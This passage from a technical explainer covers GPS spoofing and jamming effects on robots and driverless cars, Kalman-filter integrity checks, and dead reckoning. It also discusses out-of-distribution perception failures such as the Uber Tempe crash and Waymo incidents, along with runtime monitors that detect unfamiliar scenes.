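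They also overstate the risk to a robot on the ground. A plane at 10,000 metres has a line of sight to ground transmitters up to about 350 kilometres away. For a robot with its antenna one metre up, the horizon is less than four kilometres away, and buildings block much of that view. A Lithuanian drone pilot described this effect in diena.lt's 2025 report *Kaliningrado GPS slopinimas kelia chaosą*. At 60 metres his drone picked up all 31 satellites again, and he expected the number to fall if it climbed above 80. He had already lost one drone over the sea after its GPS failed. Low-altitude interference was new there, and it also disrupted GPS-guided tractors near the border.

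Drones on the Lithuanian coast had trouble throughout that summer. According to tv3.lt's *Rusai ruošiasi „Zapad“ ir blokuoja GPS*, lifeguards in Palanga stopped flying the drone that had helped them save 15 people the year before, because they feared it would fall on someone. Another pilot said that a drone without GPS drifts with the wind rather than dropping at once, and that landing it safely takes skill. A Klaipėda University drone worth €10,000 crashed into the dunes. The channel blamed Russian jamming, but the university's researcher said only that the connection had been lost, which could also mean the radio link.

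He advised pilots to use corrections from Lithuania's ground stations. These make a good fix more precise, but they don't help when a jammer blocks the satellite signals, because the drone still has to receive those signals.

The cause is also uncertain for the military drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that six of them fell on Estonian territory. One hit the chimney of a power station in March. The defence minister said the possible causes were route-setting mistakes, technical errors and Russian air defences, including electronic interference. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) adds that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Over that distance, a heading error of one degree puts a drone 17 kilometres off course, even without spoofing.

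### Checks on the satellite signal

A receiver can check the signal before it computes a position. Most receivers have automatic gain control, which adjusts an amplifier to the strength of the incoming signal. If the gain suddenly drops, there is more power in the satellite band than there should be. An article in GPS World describes a simple spoofing detector that works this way and gives results from a live attack. Shepard and colleagues caution that a power meter will typically miss false signals only slightly stronger than the real ones.

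A receiver with several antennas costs more but can detect false signals from a single transmitter, because they all arrive from one direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. A satellite operator can also digitally sign the broadcast data so that receivers can reject data from anyone else. Shepard and colleagues called for this in 2012, and Europe's Galileo system has since introduced it. A signature does not show that the signal arrived on time, so it does not protect against reflections and only partly protects against someone who rebroadcasts real signals with a delay.

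The receiver can also check the satellites' pseudoranges against each other. Four pseudoranges always produce a position, however wrong one of them is, because a solution with four unknowns can fit all four exactly. A fifth lets the receiver check for an error. If one pseudorange is 14 metres too long, usually no position will fit all five, and the misfits grow. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and find which five agree. Aircraft receivers have used this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, for decades.

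The check works best when there is a single fault. In a narrow street, several signals may be reflections at once, and the receiver may reject a good satellite because its signal is inconsistent with the reflected ones. A spoofer can also make all its false pseudoranges consistent with one false position, so the misfits are small and the check passes.

### How wrong is too wrong

A robot needs to know both where it probably is and how large its position error could be. As it runs, the system calculates an upper bound on that error, called the protection level. The alert limit is the largest protection level at which the robot may continue, and designers set it in advance from the geometry of the site.

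For a car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, the space on each side is

(3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 metres

If the protection level is 0.5 metres, the car can keep driving. If it rises to 1.2 metres, the car may already be partly in the next lane, so it should start its fallback even though its actual error could be only a few centimetres. Engineers then call the positioning unavailable.

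The dangerous case is when the protection level is 0.5 metres but the real error is 0.9 metres, because the car is then out of its lane and has had no warning. Integrity describes how rarely this happens, whereas accuracy describes the typical error. A receiver that is right to within 10 centimetres almost all the time but is 5 metres off once a day without warning has good accuracy and poor integrity.

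In practice 0.8 metres is too generous, because it leaves no room for steering errors, bends or wider vehicles. A heading error of 1.5 degrees moves the front of a five-metre car about 7 centimetres sideways. Reid and colleagues at Ford used road standards and the permitted sizes of passenger vehicles to derive limits on sideways error of 0.57 metres for American freeways and 0.29 metres for local streets. Ordinary GPS, with its error of 1 to 5 metres, is far too inaccurate for either.

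The safety target determines how often the error may exceed the bound. Reid and colleagues aimed to make driving a hundred times safer than it was on American roads in 2016, which gave a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assumed that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash, so the whole vehicle may have 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. They allotted half of these failures to the automated driving system and arrived at an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour for positioning.

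If errors followed a bell curve, one in 100 million would be larger than 5.73 standard deviations. A limit of 0.57 metres would then allow a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, with 95% of errors under 20 centimetres, the accuracy that Reid and colleagues ask for. However, reflections cause large errors much more often than a bell curve predicts. Confirming such a rate by driving is also hard, since a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road day and night would need more than eleven years to cover 100 million hours.

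### How a Kalman filter rejects a measurement

Robots usually combine their position sensors in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the position and of how uncertain that estimate is. Of the 18 papers on combined car positioning that Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 used one. In one dimension, the filter first predicts where the robot should be after a time step Δt:

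x⁻ = x + vΔt and P⁻ = P + Q

where x is the previous estimate, v is the speed, P is the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard deviation) and Q is the uncertainty that the motion adds. When a measurement z with variance R arrives, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻) and P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gain K is between 0 and 1. An uncertain prediction makes K large, so the measurement counts for more.

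Before the update, the filter tests whether the measurement is believable. It rejects z if

(z − x⁻)² / (P⁻ + R) > 3.841

which is the usual threshold, according to Shen and colleagues. Since 3.841 is 1.96 squared, the filter rejects any measurement more than 1.96 standard deviations from the prediction, including about 5% of good ones.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 9 centimetres and a high-precision satellite fix has a standard deviation of 12 centimetres. The combined standard deviation is 15 centimetres, and the filter rejects any fix more than 29 centimetres from the prediction. A fix that jumps 15 metres is 100 standard deviations away, which gives it a score of 100 squared, or 10,000, so the filter rejects it and the position estimate is unaffected.

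Now suppose the error in the fix grows by only 2 centimetres each second, with one fix a second. The gain here is 0.36, so every update moves the estimate 36% of the way from the prediction to the false position. The next prediction starts from this shifted estimate, so the gap between the fix and the prediction stays small. It settles at 2 / 0.36, or 5.6 centimetres, which scores about 0.14. With normal noise added, the filter would reject roughly 6.6% of these fixes, barely more than the usual 5%.

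After 45 seconds the fix is off by 90 centimetres and the estimate by 86, which is more than the car has to spare in its lane. The filter still calculates a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, so a protection level of 5.73 standard deviations would be only 41 centimetres. The car keeps driving and steers off course because it follows the wrong estimate. If the estimate is too far left, the car moves right to correct it.

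The filter can also average the gaps over time, since ordinary errors should cancel out. Averaging 45 fixes reduces the noise to about 2 centimetres, which is low enough to reveal the 5.6-centimetre gap. But by then the car has already crossed the line, so the robot needs a measurement that does not come from the satellites.

### How long a robot can carry on without satellites

In dead reckoning, the robot estimates its position by adding up its measured motion from the last known point. An inertial unit does this without any outside signal. The software adds up the accelerometer readings once to get speed and again to get distance, so a small constant error b in them grows with the square of time:

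error = ½bt²

With an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the position is off by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds, 0.8 metres after about 12.6 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An error of just 0.06 degrees in the software's estimate of the sensor's tilt is enough to cause this, because part of gravity is then counted as motion.

This allowance has to include the time the car takes to stop. A car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 3 m/s² needs 5 seconds to stop, so if it might be out of its lane after 12.6 seconds, it has to start braking within 7.6. On a freeway, the 0.57-metre limit of Reid and colleagues allows 10.7 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car needs 10 seconds to stop, so with only this accelerometer to rely on, it can wait less than a second for the satellite signals to return before it has to brake.

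Wheel sensors stay accurate for longer because they count wheel turns, so their error grows with distance rather than time, and a parked robot's estimated position does not drift. If a worn or soft tyre makes the wheel radius 1% smaller than the software assumes, the estimate is 1 metre off after 100 metres. A mismatch between the left and right wheels causes a larger error because it also turns the estimated heading. With wheels half a metre apart, a 1% mismatch turns the heading by a little over one degree per metre, and after 10 metres the estimated position is about a metre off to the side. Robots therefore usually take their heading from a gyroscope. Wheels also slip on ice and wet leaves, or spin against a kerb while the robot stands still, and the sensor counts these turns as travel.

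Visual odometry measures motion from camera images. The software picks out points such as the corners of windows or cracks in the pavement, finds them again in the next image and works out how the camera must have moved. One camera alone cannot distinguish a small movement past near objects from a large one past distant objects, so robots add a second camera, an inertial unit or a height sensor to get the scale. The method works for drones, which cannot measure motion by counting wheel turns.

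Visual odometry fails in the dark, in glare, or in front of a blank wall, where the camera finds no points to follow. Over water or blowing snow there are points, but they move by themselves. When a bus fills most of the picture and pulls away, the software may calculate that the robot is rolling backwards. Programs can discard points that disagree with the majority, but here most of the points are on the bus. Some newer systems use trained networks to find the points, and these can also fail in scenes unlike their training data.

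A method that drifts by 1% of the distance travelled uses up the 0.8 metres after 80 metres. A car at 15 metres a second covers that distance in just over five seconds, while a delivery robot at 4 miles an hour takes about 45. With the same sensors, the slower robot can therefore travel for much longer, but it covers the same distance.

### Matching lidar to a map

Map matching avoids this build-up of error. The robot compares its lidar scan with an existing detailed map and looks for the position where the two fit best. Each match gives a position on the map, so a small error in one does not add to the next. The positioning system in Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car software, combined lidar matching with satellite signals and an inertial unit. Shen and colleagues cite an accuracy of 5.4 centimetres for it, the best in the papers they surveyed.

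Rain and fog can spoil the match, as Shen and colleagues note, and so can an outdated map. Snow changes the shape of the ground, and a new hoarding or a row of parked lorries can hide the walls recorded on the map. On an open square there may be too little within range to match. In a long, plain tunnel, the walls fix the car's position from side to side, but every metre looks like the next, so the scan fits equally well at many points along the tunnel. The tunnel also blocks satellite signals, so the car has to rely on its wheels to measure how far it has gone.

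Lidar matching also needs a rough starting position, because searching a whole city would take too long and similar streets could give a false match. While moving, the robot uses its last position estimate. After a restart, it often relies on the satellite receiver instead, so if it reboots in a jammed area, it may be unable to determine which part of its map to search, even if the map is good.

Reid and colleagues concluded that no single technology met their requirements in all conditions. Ford's research car combined lidar, radar, cameras, a satellite receiver and an inertial unit. When two of these disagree, the software that combines their data has to work out which one is wrong.

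### When the filter rejects the wrong sensor

Shen and colleagues tested whether that combination could withstand spoofing. They ran Apollo's software on recordings from real drives and added false satellite positions. They assumed that the attacker stayed near the car and could track its true position. The car had to deviate by more than 90 centimetres to leave the road and by about 2.4 metres to enter the oncoming lane.

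When Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false positions, 71% of the results on one recording moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, because the lidar kept correcting it. But a few results exceeded two metres, and in all of these the error grew exponentially, which they call a take-over effect. This happened when ordinary sensor noise and imprecise calculations had made the filter relatively uncertain.

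When the filter's prediction is uncertain, P⁻ is large and the gain is close to 1, so a false fix pulls the estimate most of the way towards it. The update then makes P small, so the filter gives the wrong estimate too much weight in later updates. Suppose the estimate is now 2 metres off with a calculated standard deviation of 9 centimetres, and a correct lidar position arrives with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The test that should have rejected the false fix gives the lidar position a score of 377, nearly a hundred times the threshold, so the filter discards a measurement that could have corrected the error.

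Across six recordings, with two minutes for each attack, the best settings succeeded at least 97% of the time in taking the car off the road and 91.3% in putting it on the wrong side. When the researchers chose settings beforehand, which is more realistic, success averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. They worked with recordings, and mostly with one company's software as it was in 2020, so the percentages do not measure the risk to a driverless taxi today. Even without an attacker, a satellite fix that drifts because of reflections could pull an uncertain filter away in the same way.

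One remedy is to keep a second position estimate that uses only lidar, cameras and wheel sensors, without satellites, and compare it with the combined estimate. If the two differ by 2 metres, at least one is wrong, however small their stated uncertainties. Camera images of the lane markings can help show which, since a car 2 metres off centre in a 3.5-metre lane should have a line running underneath it. If the markings are worn or covered in snow, the software may be unable to tell which estimate is wrong. It should then raise the protection level to at least 2 metres, which is beyond the alert limit, so that the car starts its fallback.

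## Why scenes unlike the training data defeat learned perception

A car that checks its satellite position against the lane markings usually relies on a trained network to find those markings. Engineers can measure the network's error rate in advance only on scenes that resemble its training examples. They call a scene unlike those examples out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition beyond that, and that researchers often leave the meaning implicit.

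The term comes from statistics. Each training example pairs an input x, such as an image, with the correct answer y, such as "cyclist". The distribution of these pairs has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Let p(x) be how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) how likely each answer is for that input. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) between training and use, so that the robot meets inputs that were rare or absent in training. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer.

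### Kinds of unfamiliar scene

The most obvious kind of unfamiliar scene contains a new type of object. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, gives the example of an elephant on an American city street. If the network has no "elephant" class, any class it assigns to the animal will be wrong.

Familiar features can also appear in new combinations. Another of Koopman's examples is a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 miles an hour, perhaps on an electric scooter. Software that expects standing people to stay roughly where they are will misjudge this one. If a scene can have or lack each of 20 features, such as rain, roadworks or a police officer in the road, there are more than a million possible scenes.

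A familiar street can look different when fog lowers the contrast, a low sun dazzles the camera, or flood water covers the kerbs and reflects the sky. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flown at night with a vision system trained on daytime images. The robot itself can also be the cause. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings as examples.

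Finally, the relation between what the robot sees and what it should do can change. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops, checks and goes. If a road worker holds up the same sign on a pole, the driver has to wait until the worker turns it round. If the worker is carrying the sign back to a van, the driver can ignore it. A network that receives only a cropped image of the sign can't tell these cases apart. A network with a wider view could, but only if its training covered them.

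A change in how common each kind of object is can also cause errors, even if the objects look the same as they did in the training data. Suppose a blurred shape is ten times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when there is none. In a country where the odds of a pedestrian at such a spot are 1 to 100, a pedestrian is present about 9% of the time when the shape appears. In a country where the odds are 1 to 10, the figure is 50%. A network trained in the first country would greatly underestimate the probability of a pedestrian in the second.

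A robot can stay within all the limits of its operational design domain and still meet a scene that its network handles badly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have seen too few images to learn it. The network may also miss a sign that had enough training images, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

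### When unfamiliarity matters

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole robot. Their delivery drone may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree, but probably nothing happens if it misses an unknown breed of bird far away. A test that only counts errors would score these two missed detections equally.

A wrong label is also harmless if it leads to the same action as the right one. A delivery robot that mistakes a carnival float for a bus will still wait at the kerb, but if it mistakes the float for a building, it may roll out in front of the float.

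How long an error lasts also matters. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images, and the car can cope unless the detector misses five in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing any given five images would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But a car usually drives through one kind of weather on a trip, as Sinha and colleagues note, whereas its training images come shuffled from many trips. In fog the same cause spoils every image, so five misses in a row can be almost as likely as one.

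### How a network can be confident and wrong

A classifier calculates a score for each class it knows and usually turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where zₖ is the score for class k and n is the number of classes. Suppose a network knows only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the camera shows it the elephant. The scores might be 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the probabilities are 93.6% for a vehicle, 4.7% for a cyclist and 1.7% for a pedestrian. Dividing by the total forces them to add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

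The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 give the same three probabilities, although the elephant now matches every class poorly. The 93.6% means that "vehicle" is the best match of the three classes, which may still be a poor match.

Developers can add a class for everything else, but they have to train it on examples, which can't cover every possible object. Many object detectors make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so they can give every class a low probability. They may then fail to report an unfamiliar object, such as an elephant, which can be worse for a self-driving car than a wrong label.

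Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, can be highly confident about meaningless inputs. Under a mild condition, as all the numbers in almost any input are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the network's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100%.

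This happens because these networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes linearly. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region. If one score then rises by 3 at each step and its nearest rival by 2, the gap between them grows by 10 in ten steps. With two classes, a gap of 10 is enough for softmax to give the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.995%.

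Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so they also tested real images. They trained a network on small photographs of ten classes of animal and vehicle, and its average confidence on new photographs from those classes was 95%. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, it was still 80%. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the images from the ten classes would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

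They then retrained the network with noise images and penalised it for being confident about them. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, but on photographs of other kinds of everyday object it stayed at 76%. The second result is more worrying for a robot, because an unfamiliar thing on a road will often look more like ordinary traffic than a house number does. The networks were small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a driverless car would perform today, but they show why low confidence is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar objects.

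### From a changing label to a collision in Tempe

A wrong label causes harm through the later stages of the software. A tracker links detections over time to estimate how each object is moving, and errors at this stage affect the prediction and planning that follow.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it from 45 miles an hour in about 29 metres. But the system first classified her as a vehicle, later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

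*Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the label changed. Suppose someone is four metres to the side of the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second. Two positions recorded half a second apart are 0.7 metres apart, so the software can calculate that the person will enter the lane in just under three seconds. If a new label erases the earlier position, the software can't calculate a speed from the one that remains. The predictor then has to assume a motion, and it may assume that the person is standing still.

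The planner worked from these predictions. According to the same article, 1.5 seconds before impact it made a plan to swerve around an obstacle it treated as stationary. Moments later the lidar data showed a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the software dropped the plan. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined it could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, but to rely on the operator, who had been looking down at her phone. At 40 miles an hour the car needed about 23 metres to stop and had about 21. Braking hard immediately would still have cut its speed at impact to roughly a quarter of that.

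Uber had also not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings. Classification, prediction and planning therefore all failed, although the sensors had detected the pedestrian in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

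The NTSB's findings concern Uber's failure to manage known limits of the system, including its removal of a second operator and its deactivation of Volvo's automatic braking. The NTSB did not establish that the scene was out-of-distribution, which would have required comparing it with Uber's training data.

### A pickup truck facing the wrong way

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a prediction failure. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

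Vehicles usually travel in the direction they point, so their heading helps to predict their path. Here the pickup's heading was misleading because a tow truck was pulling it. Waymo concluded that its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two vehicles kept pointing in different directions. It reported no failure to detect the pickup.

In the second crash, the Waymo car ran the same software as the first and made the same mistake, whereas you could infer little about the next human driver from one driver's misjudgement. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished in January. The recall, its first, covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024).

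Waymo called the scenario rare and unusual. It looks like familiar objects in a new arrangement, but the company has not said whether its training data contained vehicles towed backwards. If it contained a few, the problem would be a gap in learning rather than an entirely new kind of scene.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait until the sign folds back. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, then opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

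More cases came from Austin, where the school district had counted about two dozen by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None involved a collision, and Waymo maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. But in at least one case, a car passed while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter cited in BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*.

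In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but some still passed stopped school buses afterwards. The NTSB is investigating a case from 12 January 2026, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another from 25 March. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of such violations in Austin in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. These counts do not show which group passes stopped buses at a higher rate, because they do not include how many buses each group met.

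It is not clear which stage failed. The network may have missed the lights or the folding sign, or the planner may have lacked a rule for some positions of the bus. NHTSA's opening document describes the violation but gives no cause. According to Koopman, the car in the January case sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered incorrectly. The onboard software had therefore at least registered that there might be one.

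The school bus shows how context changes the required action, since its stop sign means "wait" rather than "stop, then go". But school buses are common in American cities, and there is no public evidence that these scenes were outside Waymo's training data, so calling them unfamiliar would be a guess.

### Flood water

The depth of flood water is hard to judge even for a person, because the surface looks much the same at ten centimetres as at sixty. Still water reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the car, which leaves a gap in the scan. If the reflected pulse hits a wall or vehicle and returns, that object seems to be below the road. A camera may show reflected sky where the tarmac should be.

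On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into flood water in San Antonio, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. A month later, Waymo cars drove into flooded streets in Atlanta, and one stalled with the water near its headlights. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

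These cars drove into the water, but the published accounts don't establish why. The perception software may have mistaken the water for wet road, or it may have detected water that the planner then classified as passable. Waymo's remedies included tighter limits in heavy rain and less access to areas where flash floods could occur. Both keep the car away from floods without requiring it to recognise deep water better.

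Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that 58.7 millimetres of rain fell in downtown San Francisco on 18 November 2026, nearly the average for the whole month. At least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, and the company suspended its service shortly after 11 in the morning. One car stopped in a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

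Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, which could mean two different failures. If water disabled a car, the mistake was entering it, as in Texas. If the software recognised the water and stopped, perception may have worked, and the mistake was where the car stopped. Waymo had not published a cause for each car, so the November cases can't be assigned to a single stage. The amount of flood water in the training data is also unknown.

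### Will more data and larger models solve it?

One side of this debate expects unfamiliar scenes to become rare as companies collect more data and train larger models. Sinha and colleagues found in 2022 research that these two measures, along with building in domain knowledge, often did the most to help networks cope with new conditions. A network that has seen a thousand towed vehicles at many angles is less likely to misjudge the next one. Fleets also collect such examples as they drive, and the next update can give every car what was learned from one car's data.

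Waymo's safety record fits this view. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* cites the company's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that the claim had risen to 94% by the summer of 2026. Both figures are Waymo's own, and they may cover different roads and cities. They also leave out most of the failures described above, since a car that passes a school bus or blocks a flooded junction usually injures nobody.

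Vision-language-action models are the latest proposed way to handle unfamiliar scenes. They turn camera images into a driving path or commands, and some also write out their reasoning. Developers usually start from a network already trained on text and pictures from the web, so the model may have learned what an elephant or a flooded street is without seeing one in driving data. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* mentions that Nvidia is developing cars that reason more like people for such scenes, but gives no test results.

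Sinha and colleagues warned that it is hard to connect knowledge from text to a robot's own sensor data, such as lidar. A model may describe a flood correctly but fail to estimate its depth. Reasoning also takes time, during which the car keeps moving. Testing is difficult too, because it is hard to check whether a supposedly new scene appeared in the model's web training data.

Others argue that rare cases will keep appearing. Koopman calls it impracticable to train on enough of them, especially where the context changes what the car should do. He also defines an edge case as anything that training has covered too little, however ordinary it seems to people. By the summer of 2026, Waymo's fleet had quintupled and operated in 15 metropolitan areas. On the Fourth of July, at least two of its cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire.

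Both sides can be right, because one measures failures per mile and the other failures per month. Suppose a scene the software can't handle occurs once every ten million miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. A fleet of 800 cars meets it about every 83 days, and a fleet of 4,000 about every 17. The larger fleet needs software that fails one-fifth as often per mile to keep the number of incidents per month from growing.

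The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough figure for the chance that the next unusual scene a fleet records will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds recorded exactly once, divided by the total number of unusual scenes recorded. If a company has logged a million unusual scenes, and 20,000 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 2%. More driving usually lowers this figure, but the estimate assumes that the next scene comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, which isn't true in a new city or a first winter with snow.

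Several of Waymo's worst problems in 2026 involved familiar kinds of scene. In November it recalled more than 4,400 cars over problems with closed motorway lanes and junctions with manual traffic control. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Its cars had also had trouble with floods and school buses again after a recall. In July a federal regulator had already rejected rarity as an excuse, writing that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

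More examples may still help with these, but the repeats show that knowing about a problem and having data on it may not lead to a quick fix. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that when forecasters expected more storms in the city, Waymo took its cars off the road without waiting for a fix, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the flooding began.

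## Monitors that detect unfamiliar scenes while the robot runs

A company can get a forecast of a storm but not of an elephant or a pickup being towed backwards, so a robot has to detect such scenes as it meets them. Engineers use a runtime monitor for this, a component that watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

Most monitors for trained perception have the same form. They calculate a score s(x) from the current input x and raise an alarm if

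s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that engineers choose in advance. The score can come from the image itself, from the network's features (the numbers that its inner layers calculate) or from its output.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check that conditions are inside the operational design domain, for example that visibility is good enough. Others detect inputs unlike the training data, or signs that the monitored network is making a mistake. A robot may need all of these.

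### Five common scores

In their October 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues divide detection methods into filters, which use the perception network itself, and wrappers, which add a separate algorithm around it. Filters need little extra computing, but they depend on the same network that may be failing. Wrappers are more independent of that network but usually need more computing.

The simplest filter uses the highest softmax probability:

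s(x) = 1 − max pₖ

This monitor generally misses mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. For example, if the network labels an elephant "vehicle" with a probability of 93.6%, the elephant scores only 0.064, and the monitor would probably not raise an alarm.

The energy score keeps the size of the class scores zₖ, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

High energy means no class matches well. If the elephant's class scores are 5, 2 and 1, its energy is −5.1. If they are −5, −8 and −9, its energy is +4.9, although the softmax probabilities are the same. A threshold of zero would therefore catch the elephant only when it matches every class poorly. It would miss an unfamiliar object that strongly resembles a vehicle, because that object's energy is low.

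Another approach measures how far the network's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance D takes into account how the features normally vary together:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the list of features for the current image, μ is their average for one class in training, and Σ is their covariance. The monitor uses the distance to the nearest class. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image in which both are 2 above average has a distance of 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9, because that combination is very rare in training.

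This score misses objects whose features look ordinary. Hodge and colleagues call this problem a feature gap. A new object can be a quite different kind of thing from a known one but have a similar shape or texture.

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. The score is the variance of their answers:

s(x) = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

where M is the number of networks, pₘ is the probability that network m gives to a class, and p̄ is the average. If five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6 and the score is 0.068. If all five give 0.6, the score is zero. An ensemble misses mistakes that its members share, which is likely when they learned from the same images. Five networks also need about five times the computing. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical uses at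 run time.

Finally, an autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Engineers train it on ordinary images and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average error over the N pixels:

s(x) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a pixel and x̂ᵢ its rebuilt value. Small objects are a weakness. If a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels in an image of a million, and each of those adds 0.2 to the total, the score rises by only 0.0002. A change in the light could easily affect it more. An autoencoder may also rebuild a strange object well if it consists of ordinary edges and colours.

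Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no method came first on every dataset and network, although the simple softmax score did best overall. All these scores have more trouble detecting things that look much like the training data but mean something different, such as a pickup facing the wrong way behind a tow truck.

Dario and colleagues add that researchers designed most of these methods for networks that label a whole image, and few for networks that locate objects in it. If an object detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box or class scores for that person, so a monitor that only scores detected objects has nothing to evaluate.

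### Checks against other sensors and physical limits

A monitor can also compare the outputs of two sensors, without judging whether the scene is familiar. If the lidar detects a solid object where the network processing the camera images classifies the road as free, at least one of them is wrong. This comparison can reveal a pedestrian the network missed, even when the network's confidence is high.

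Lidar can also test whether a detected object has a believable size. For a simple camera,

height = distance × height in pixels / focal length in pixels

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a figure that is 100 pixels tall in the image and 17 metres away according to the lidar is 1.7 metres tall. If the lidar measures 60 metres, the figure would be 6 metres tall and is more likely part of a billboard.

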